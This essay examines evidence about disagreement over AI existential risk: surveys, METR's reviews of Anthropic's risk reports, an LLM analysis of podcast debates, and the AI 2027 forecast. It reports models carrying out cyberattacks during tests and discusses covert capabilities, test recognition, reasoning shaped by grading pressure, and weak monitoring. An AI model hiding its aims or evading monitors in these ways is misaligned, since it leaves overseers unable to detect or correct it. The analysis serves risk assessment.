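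Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but the numbers are modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. A few people could account for much of this correlation. The safety researchers, most of whom came from an AI safety fellowship programme, were much more worried than the other respondents and much more familiar with the terms. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents didn't know "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation.

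Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people read about dangers that worry them. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports a similar pattern among the blog's readers, with those who knew less about AI risk thinking it less important (a correlation of 0.47). The post suggests that people study the subject because they think it matters.

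Readers who stay skeptical may also stop reading early. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes Philip Trammell's account of this. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument in three stages, each stage convinces half of those who hear it, and anyone unconvinced stops listening. Of the 250 who hear the last stage, half accept the conclusion. If all 1,000 had heard every stage, only an eighth would have accepted all three. Believers will notice that people who know the whole argument are four times as likely to accept it as the group overall, and conclude that the others just haven't read enough. This would happen whether or not the argument was sound. One commenter replied that critics' published answers are evidence too, and said they had become more worried partly because those answers seemed to miss the main points.

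Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who think AI is dangerous may avoid careers building it. That would make machine-learning experts less worried than they would be if careers were assigned at random.

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages. Three warned about AI or technology in general, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to be confident that the passages had caused it. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. A passage that takes under five minutes to read also can't teach someone much of an unfamiliar literature.

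In Slate Star Codex's controlled experiment, long essays moved readers' opinions by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two thirds of the effect remained a month later. Hearing only one side may exaggerate such effects. A commenter on AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* was dismayed that adding counterarguments "so dramatically reverses the sign".

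### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, followed by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

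The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. That makes the event sound more persuasive than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer at all. The effect depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
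|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what we would expect if missing information explained the disagreement. Newcomers change their answers when they hear new arguments, while people who know the subject have already taken those arguments into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. But the experts' average fell because just two people lowered their answers, which could easily be chance.

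The same pattern would appear if newcomers were more easily swayed by a confident speaker, or felt pressure to agree after listening to one for an hour. The study had no control group, and it measured opinions only on the day of the talk. People rated their prior familiarity after the talk, which might have changed their idea of how much they had known. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

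Before the event, familiarity had no significant link with people's estimates, whereas in Field's survey the people who knew more were more worried. The difference may be due to the audience, who had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question that didn't assume companies would be unimpeded. Few people who had studied the arguments and dismissed them would have come, so this audience is a poor test of whether knowledge and concern go together.

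Someone who moved from 50.5% to 56.9% would have treated the evening as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The same ratio would move the median skeptic in the 2023 study from 0.12% to 0.16%.

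## METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk finding

Everyone at the Harvard talk heard the same arguments, but much of the best evidence about current AI models is confidential. A company tests its own models and decides what to publish, so outsiders have to rely on the company or on a reviewer it has given access. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's finding that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low, but largely for a different reason.

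### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August and covers the company's models as of 15 July. METR reviewed its section on *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in settings where this could do great harm. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low". Several of its claims are explicitly about catastrophic harm, although SiliconANGLE describes misalignment as a category of smaller hazards.

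The rating applies only to existing models, so it is much narrower than p(doom). An earlier report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the internal review of that report, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Someone could accept both estimates, because most of the danger may come from systems that nobody has built yet.

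Anthropic's argument in August 2026 consists of eight claims, with likelihoods in words:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the abilities they would need to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. It is very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment that is *pervasive*, affecting their behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed.
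4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
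8. The risk from misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model is low.

The first claim is about what the models can do, the next three are about what they are inclined to do, and the fifth and sixth are about what would stop them. Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards where a model has hidden aims that affect everything it does. For that case, it relies mostly on the models' limited abilities and on having ruled out such aims.

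Anthropic argues that four grounds together make such misalignment "very unlikely". It considers the misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and also based on its assessment of the current ones. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" based on experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and also based on an examination of how it trained these particular models.

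How much the four grounds together should lower a reader's estimate depends on how far they overlap. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and that "unlikely" evidence alone would lower this to 20% and "somewhat unlikely" evidence to 35%. If the four grounds, two of each strength, are independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives about 1.8%. But a model that hides its aims well might pass the current assessment for the same reason that earlier models passed theirs. If all four grounds would fail together, the estimate should stay near 20%.

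### What the reviewers could see

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material omitted from the public version. They could spot a weak argument or a worrying example in it, but could not discover anything Anthropic had omitted from both versions.

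Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions. In response to its comments, the reviewers made minor changes to their wording and methodology but kept their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto still makes it harder to judge a series of reviews. If a company blocked the most critical reviews, readers would see only the milder ones and might not know the others existed.

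The reviewers had started before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, and they expected later work to come with more access.

### The same rating for different reasons

Of Anthropic's three main kinds of reassurance, Jurkovic and colleagues gave the most weight to the models' limited capabilities, which were the main reason for their best guess that the risk was low. They gave less weight to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also gave less weight to safeguards, because they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

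In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covers the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate, but it omits the reviewers' reasons for thinking the risk was low, which matter most for predicting what they would say about the next model.

To see why, suppose a company and a reviewer each estimate the risk of catastrophe by multiplying the probability that a model would attempt one by the probability that the attempt would succeed. The numbers below are invented. The last two rows are for a later, more capable model, and the company and the reviewer both think an attempt by that model would have a 50% chance of success.

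| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 0.2% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Reviewer, current model | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Company, more capable model | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer, more capable model | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The reviewer and the company start with the same total estimate because their disagreements cancel out. The reviewer thinks an attempt is 50 times as likely as the company does, but thinks success is only one-fiftieth as likely. Once the AI's abilities grow, the company's estimate rises fivefold and the reviewer's rises 250-fold.

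They would also react differently to learning that the current model would certainly make an attempt. The company's estimate would rise from 0.02% to 10%, but the reviewer's would rise only to 0.2%. The larger crux is therefore the model's aims for the company and its abilities for the reviewer. A regulator who saw only the two matching totals would have no reason to look for either crux.

The difference is smaller than it seems, since Anthropic's first claim is also about limited abilities. METR and Anthropic may not agree on the total risk, because both called it "low" without giving a number. One person might use that word for a risk of one in a hundred and another for one in ten thousand.

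The reviewers' main reason for reassurance rests on what the models cannot do, so like other arguments of this kind, it will weaken as models improve. The models were already more than three months old when METR published its review. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that abilities and inclinations relevant to the risk might change suddenly as models grow.

### What readers can infer from withheld examples

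The reviewers' lower opinion of the monitoring came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. They thought the public evidence as a whole gave too good an impression, although the public version did include some unflattering material. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources" among the public version's topics.

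If the public report alone persuaded someone that Anthropic would probably catch a misbehaving model, and they trust the reviewers, they should now be less sure. They can't tell how much less, because they don't know how many examples there were, how serious they were, or whether Anthropic has since fixed the problems. They also can't check whether they would have interpreted the examples as the reviewers did.

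The reviewers had already seen the withheld examples when they called the risk low. Adopting their overall rating and then raising it because of those examples would count the same evidence twice.

Redactions that no reviewer has described are hard to interpret. A company can have good reasons for them, such as hiding weak defences from attackers. A redaction is evidence of bad news only if the company redacts unfavourable passages more often than favourable ones. If it redacts them twice as often, each redaction has a likelihood ratio of two in favour of bad news. Outsiders usually can't estimate this ratio, but a reviewer who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions can.

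### Whether the methods would have noticed a higher risk

Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This criticism is more basic than pointing out a mistake in the argument, because it affects how much anyone can learn from a reassuring result.

Suppose a company's assessment comes back clean 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A clean result is then only about 1.2 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high, so someone who started with a 10% credence that the risk is high would drop only to 8.6%. If the assessment instead missed a high risk just 10% of the time, the same published result would lower their credence to 1.2%. If they couldn't tell which kind of assessment the company had used and gave each an even chance, the result would lower their credence to 5%.

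Two limitations that Anthropic lists would make its methods less sensitive in this way. The models might recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes. Mowshowitz's list of topics from the report also includes training that put the models' written reasoning under "grading pressure". If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever its aims, which would make the reasoning a less reliable sign of those aims.

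The report also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, of the risk assessment. Any gaps Claude found in the argument would be worth knowing about, but its approval would be weak evidence that it is safe, because a model hiding dangerous aims would have strong reason to approve.

A developer can measure sensitivity by planting problems and counting how many its methods find, or by checking whether a new search finds known cases. Anthropic made the second kind of check after its models' break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found all four incidents,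 but no others as serious.

Finding all four again is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that catches 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that catches only half would do so about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incidents. Having to hand over its records for outside review led Anthropic to find the fourth incident, a benefit of the review that readers of METR's conclusions could easily miss.

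### Earlier and later reviews

METR had accepted Anthropic's ratings before while criticising the support for them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed no significant risk of this kind. It thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the models' inclinations and its own monitoring, but agreed partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. The main elements of the October 2026 verdict were therefore already present a year earlier, when the models were much weaker.

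METR (2026) had more information in March 2026, when it reviewed a report about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied five passages redacted from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own measurements of the model's capabilities. The October review used none of these additional sources, which makes it harder for readers to treat the series as the same assessment repeated over time.

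In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked for larger, more detailed surveys and for evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

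METR would probably have disagreed with the low-risk rating if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Here too, Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion from different evidence. The lack of public reports is good evidence only if automation on that scale would be hard to hide, which is more plausible for a model sold to the public than for one that a company uses only internally.

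The unreleased Model 2 is of the second kind. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff use it heavily for tasks such as writing software and generating training data. Anthropic thought automated research might become a concern once the pace of progress had doubled. In August it judged that this had not happened, though with less confidence. In November, after seeing extensive non-public data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That finding should matter more to someone whose low risk estimate depends mainly on the models' limited capability than to someone who trusts the models' aims.

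### What a reviewer could publish

The format of the 2025 pilot report would have made the October disagreement easier to find. For each way a catastrophe might happen, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, its inclinations, the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and other factors. A reviewer could fill in the same breakdown and compare it with the company's. Even rough numbers with wide ranges would be better than words.

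A reviewer could also publish two estimates for each part, one based on the public version and one that includes the withheld material. Suppose the reviewer would give an 80% chance that monitoring catches a serious attempt on the public evidence, but 50% after reading the withheld examples. The odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the examples have a likelihood ratio of 4 against the monitoring. An outsider who had put the chance at 90% could apply the same ratio and get 69% without seeing the examples. This works only if the outsider trusts the reviewer's reading of the examples and had not already allowed for something like them.

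METR has started to publish part of this information. In its spring assessment of four companies, METR said it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

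In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders need the evidence itself, because nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment". The science is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A financial auditor can certify accounts without publishing every invoice, because other accountants know what the auditor checked for. AI reviewers have no common standard yet, so two reviewers could read the same confidential file and reach different ratings.

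A published likelihood ratio would not solve that problem, and in some cases a reviewer could not honestly give a single ratio. METR found that much of the evidence redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders would learn more from a range of ratios, with the interpretation behind each end, than from the word "low". But some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

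## Extracting points of disagreement from public interviews

Outsiders can read hundreds of hours of interviews in which researchers and company heads explain why they do or don't fear AI, even though they can't read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessments. In these interviews, it is hard to find exactly where two people disagree because they usually answer an interviewer rather than each other and leave some of their reasoning unsaid.

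In *Why They Disagree*, the academics Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used language models to look for points of disagreement in public interviews. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the September 2026 revision covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The interviews often last two or three hours, and the guests include many well-known optimists and pessimists about AI.

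### Breaking an argument into premises

The models first summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then list the guest's conclusions, the *premises* (supporting claims) behind each one, and how the premises connect. For each task, a DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model work separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares their answers and writes the final version. A typical chain of reasoning has five premises, each of one type:

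- *Definition*: what a term covers. The investor Marc Andreessen holds that claims nobody can test are speculation, not science.
- *Current fact*: what is or was the case. Yampolskiy says that formal verification of software never reaches complete certainty.
- *Forecast*: what will happen. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually.
- *Cause*: what leads to what. LeCun says that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them.
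- *Value*: what is good or bad. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, considers it desirable to move people from worse jobs to better ones.

The models also add *implicit premises*, which a guest's argument needs but the guest didn't state. Yampolskiy compares permanent AI safety to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. If people could keep complex software free of bugs, this comparison wouldn't suggest that AI safety is hopeless, so the models added the premise that nobody has ever done so. He later says "There is always a bug" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, which supports that premise.

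The models then compare an optimistic chain with a pessimistic one on the same topic. They check whether one person could hold both conclusions and, if not, look for premises that clash. A clash is *derivative* if it would disappear once the two people settled some other clash, and a *root* if it wouldn't. A pair of chains can have several roots.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy compared

LeCun puts the risk below 0.01% and Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Fridman interviewed both in the first half of 2024, when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist. The models attributed 15 premises to LeCun, leading to the conclusion that people overstate catastrophic risks and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. They attributed eight to Yampolskiy, who concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.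 They found seven clashes:

| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will arrive gradually | AI will keep improving, modify itself and meet malicious people | Forecast | Root |
| Developers can add guardrails at each stage | Permanent safety needs software with no bugs for a century or more | Cause | Derivative |
| Developers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | Nobody can fully verify a system, especially one that modifies itself | Fact | Derivative |
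| Better AI is more controllable, and so safer | A self-modifying system can store code elsewhere, so no guarantee lasts | Cause | Derivative |
| AI is like the turbojet, which engineers made safe over decades | Safe AI is like a perpetual motion machine | Cause | Derivative |
| Good AI systems can stop rogue ones | Existential risks allow no second chance | Cause | Root |
| Countermeasures have always followed new technologies | Existential risks allow no second chance | Fact | Root |

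In the models' analysis, all four derivative clashes would disappear if the two men agreed about how AI will develop. The other two root disagreements are about whether people could recover from a failure. So the dispute depends on how fast capability arrives and whether failures are recoverable.

The interviews support recovery as a root disagreement better than they support speed. Yampolskiy told Fridman that defenders could keep up "for a while" but not indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence would eventually be too big. When Fridman suggested that all this might take decades rather than years, Yampolskiy said he could go with that. Slow progress can still include sudden jumps, and Yampolskiy also worries that a model could become superintelligent partway through training, before anyone tests it. But even if he were sure that progress would be gradual, he would probably still say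 that nobody can verify a system that rewrites itself, so the disagreement about verification doesn't seem to derive from the one about speed.

The models missed LeCun's most direct statement about recovering from safety mistakes, which isn't among his 15 premises. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls it "ridiculous" to think that we will die if we get safety slightly wrong. The models still found the same dispute through other things he said.

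The models also missed some points of agreement. LeCun doesn't expect a mathematical proof that AI is safe, so part of the dispute is about whether we need one. An engineer could consistently say that nobody can guarantee an airliner will never crash and that the risk is manageable. LeCun also agrees that language models aren't controllable. He expects to control a different kind of AI, which would choose its outputs by pursuing explicit objectives with built-in guardrails. His argument therefore also depends on the forecast that developers will switch to such systems before AI becomes dangerous. The models didn't list this forecast, even as an implicit premise, though it is easier to monitor than most of the premises they listed. As of late 2026, the leading systems are still built on language models.

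Fridman also read Yampolskiy a post in which LeCun argued that people control AI's risks because they build it. Yampolskiy replied that developers now grow a model like a plant and find out afterwards what it can do. Koçak and colleagues used this contrast between AI that people design and AI whose abilities emerge to sum up the whole debate about existential risk, although it isn't one of the seven clashes.

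### What the clashes have in common

The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, 209 of them about existential risk. Of these 209, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except for 40 pairs from the same person, gives 9,182 pairs. The models judged that the conclusions contradict each other in 82% of these pairs. The rest mostly differ in emphasis or concern different dangers.

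Guests state many more facts than forecasts, so we would expect more clashes over facts even if clashes fell on premises at random. LeCun and Yampolskiy have 23 premises between them: 12 facts, seven causes, three forecasts and one definition. If their clashes fell at random, about 13% would be over forecasts, but one of their three roots is a forecast. The table shows the averages for existential risk and for AI companionship (the use of AI for friendship, romance or emotional support).

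| Type | Existential risk: share of roots | Expected by chance | Companionship: share of roots | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40% | 29% | 42% | 24% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| Current fact | 19% | 39% | 7% | 34% |
| Value | 11% | 17% | 30% | 26% |
| Definition | 4% | 5% | 10% | 4% |

In the debate on existential risk, causes and forecasts make up two thirds of the roots of disagreement, while facts appear about half as often as expected by chance. Koçak and colleagues note that this agrees with the 2023 adversarial collaboration. In a third debate, about jobs, forecasts alone account for 48% of the roots.

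Values and definitions matter more in the companionship debate. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can relieve loneliness and said 80% of conversations with her company's chatbot make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worried about AI personas on dating apps because he thinks real human contact is preferable. More data on users' moods wouldn't settle whether a chatbot can stand in for a friend. But Huberman was not replying to Kuyda, so we don't know whether he accepts her figure.

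This contrast is less certain than it appears in the table. The companionship debate has only 65 opposed conclusions, and neither values nor definitions are statistically significantly above their expected share. Guests also talk about values more in that debate, so disagreements about values have more chances to arise. The difference in forecasts is clearer. Their share is 11 to 19 percentage points above expected on existential risk, but between 8 points below and 7 points above on companionship.

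Even the results on existential risk come from only 193 opposed conclusions, each of which appears in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error, but they treated conclusions from the same guest as independent, so the true margins are probably wider.

### What could settle each type of disagreement

LeCun said that a language model gives no real help with building a biological weapon to someone who already has a search engine and a library. Researchers can test this factual claim by giving some people a model and others only the search engine. The result applies only to the models they test, so a claim that was true in 2024 may be false now.

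In 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI to take at least another decade and probably much more, so it is too early to confirm his forecast. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a 2026 speech at a UN event in which LeCun still considered fears about AI overblown. LeCun and Yampolskiy would each have to forecast nearer events to test their views on extinction.

Researchers can test some causal claims, such as the claim that good AI systems can stop rogue ones. They could set AI defenders against AI attackers on a copy of a company's network. The result would provide little evidence about attackers far more capable than the defenders, which is the case that worries Yampolskiy.

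People who disagree about a definition can agree on one or use a separate word for each meaning, but people who disagree about values can only negotiate. Yampolskiy told Fridman that building superintelligence would be an experiment on eight billion people who can't give informed consent, because they don't understand what they would be consenting to. Someone could accept his risk estimate and still think the benefits justify the experiment. The models included no value premise in either man's chain, so this objection doesn't appear in the comparison. Koçak and colleagues say that both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but some guests on the podcast object to it less strongly. One argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because something interesting could still go on in the universe.

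The type that the models assign to a claim can be a poor guide to what would settle a dispute about it. For example, they classified "existential risks allow no second chance" as a fact, but it is true by definition. The open question, which nobody can settle by looking it up, is whether an AI failure would be that severe before people had learned from smaller ones.

The five types also don't cover disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as untestable, while Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI system could deceive its operators and escape. The models classified the two men's root disagreement about testability as one of fact, although Koçak and colleagues' rule puts disputes over evidence under values. They acknowledge this gap, which matters whenever one person distrusts long theoretical arguments and the other doesn't.

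### How far to trust the extraction

Two doctoral students checked 200 chains that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 chains without reservation. In an earlier round, at least one of them had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. Both rounds used the same 30 summaries, so the improvement may not carry over fully to new ones. The students started from summaries that models had written. The main results also depend on judgments about which premises clash and which clashes are roots, and nobody reports a similar human check of those.

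For existential risk, the DeepSeek and Anthropic models both found the same clash 74% of the time, and both matched the final decision about whether it was a root 72.5% of the time. Models can agree and still be wrong. In a 2023 study, Koçak, Puranam and a colleague found that language models could diagnose the sources of a conflict nearly as well as people, but attributed too many conflicts to different beliefs about causes. If newer models have the same bias, it would explain part of the 40% share for beliefs about causes, but not the excess of forecasts. Because the bias should affect all three debates, comparisons between debates are more reliable than the shares themselves.

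The models also supplied many premises that guests left implicit, including 42.5% of the value premises across all the interviews. The finding that values seldom clash therefore depends partly on the values the models attributed to guests. Models may also favor certain positions on AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers. Nobody has shown that such leanings affected the extraction, but researchers could check by repeating it with models that give very different estimates.

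Even a perfect extraction would contain only the reasons people gave in public. The method assumes that guests try to be consistent, but it doesn't assume they are sincere. LeCun's employer gave its models away and had an interest in people thinking that was safe, while Yampolskiy had a new book about uncontrollable AI. One host chose all the guests, so they may not represent AI experts in general. The pairs can also combine interviews from years apart, so a guest in 2018 and another in 2026 could contradict each other about what AI can do even though both were right when they spoke.

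The method also uses no probabilities, so it counts LeCun and Yampolskiy's three roots equally and can't show how much of a numerical gap each premise explains, whereas comparing Carlsmith's steps can. A root may not be a crux, because the method uses the models to check whether settling it would remove other clashes, not whether it would change anyone's risk estimate. To test for cruxes, someone would have to ask both men how their estimates would change if they learned that AI will arrive gradually, and then if they learned instead that people can recover from any failure. Judging by the interview, a gradual arrival would hardly lower Yampolskiy's estimate, while a guarantee of recovery would remove his main reason for it.

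## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two forecasts compared by their authors

Lex Fridman interviewed LeCun and Yampolskiy separately, so neither could correct the other's account of their disagreement. Two teams with similarly opposed views had that chance in 2025. Each published a widely read forecast of AI's future in April, and in November members of both teams published a joint text on what they agreed about.

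*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research, so AI helps build better AI and soon becomes superintelligent. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the users who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military, and that superintelligent systems could then clear away obstacles such as red tape. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, even if particular details were unlikely. The scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing.

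Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because companies must turn new methods into products, and people and organisations must then change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned the factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of advanced AI through auditing, monitoring and limits on what each system can access.

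### What the two teams agreed on

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a text based on conversations with both teams, and everyone rewrote it until it represented their views. This text became *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

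Much of the comparison concerns *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, because automating one part of a job or research process makes another part the bottleneck. They agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade, and that it probably won't arrive before 2029. They also thought AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of that year.

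Both teams want independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also want governments to watch for companies secretly automating AI research.

Some of this agreement depends on loose wording. Someone who gives strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and someone who gives it 1% could both say "probably not before 2029". If it did arrive by then, the likelihood ratio would favour the first person by 40 to 1, and if it didn't, it would favour the second by about 1.7 to 1. The shared wording therefore obscures one of the best available tests of their views.

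Both teams also expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 puts that shared forecast in doubt but doesn't favour either team.

Their remaining disagreements form a causal chain:

| Step | AI 2027 team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability | Strong AGI is more likely than not within a decade | Strong AGI needs slow feedback from real-world use |
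| AI's effect on AI research | Full automation brings an explosion of ability | Outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, hold progress back |
| Adoption | The boldest users set the pace | Habits, organisations and rules set the pace |
| From capability to power | Other controls fail on superhuman AI, so alignment is essential | People can keep very capable AI from gaining dangerous power |
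| Policy | Prepare for superintelligence now | Build resilience and don't restrict who can have powerful AI |

### Capability and automated research

Benchmark scores can't distinguish between the two views, because both teams expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They named ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, as one where this might happen. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a 100% score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

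Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because learning on real roads is slow and mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the limit is how much AI learns from each experience, and that can improve. A reader of the joint text suggested asking whether Narayanan and Kapoor would be surprised by an AI that could handle complex travel bookings after ten examples instead of 10,000. If so, such a system would be a crux for them, and it could appear long before strong AGI.

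The AI 2027 team has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Between April and November 2025, the median year for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 for Kokotajlo, from 2031 to 2035 for Lifland and from 2031 to 2033 for Larsen. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An AI system reaches that milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again in the next update.

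The AI 2027 team sees AI's effect on AI research as the main disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't a crux for them, because a better-designed AI system would still face the same outside limits. But in a footnote to a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI that does the same in turn. Learning that this had happened would therefore change their estimate, which makes it a crux.

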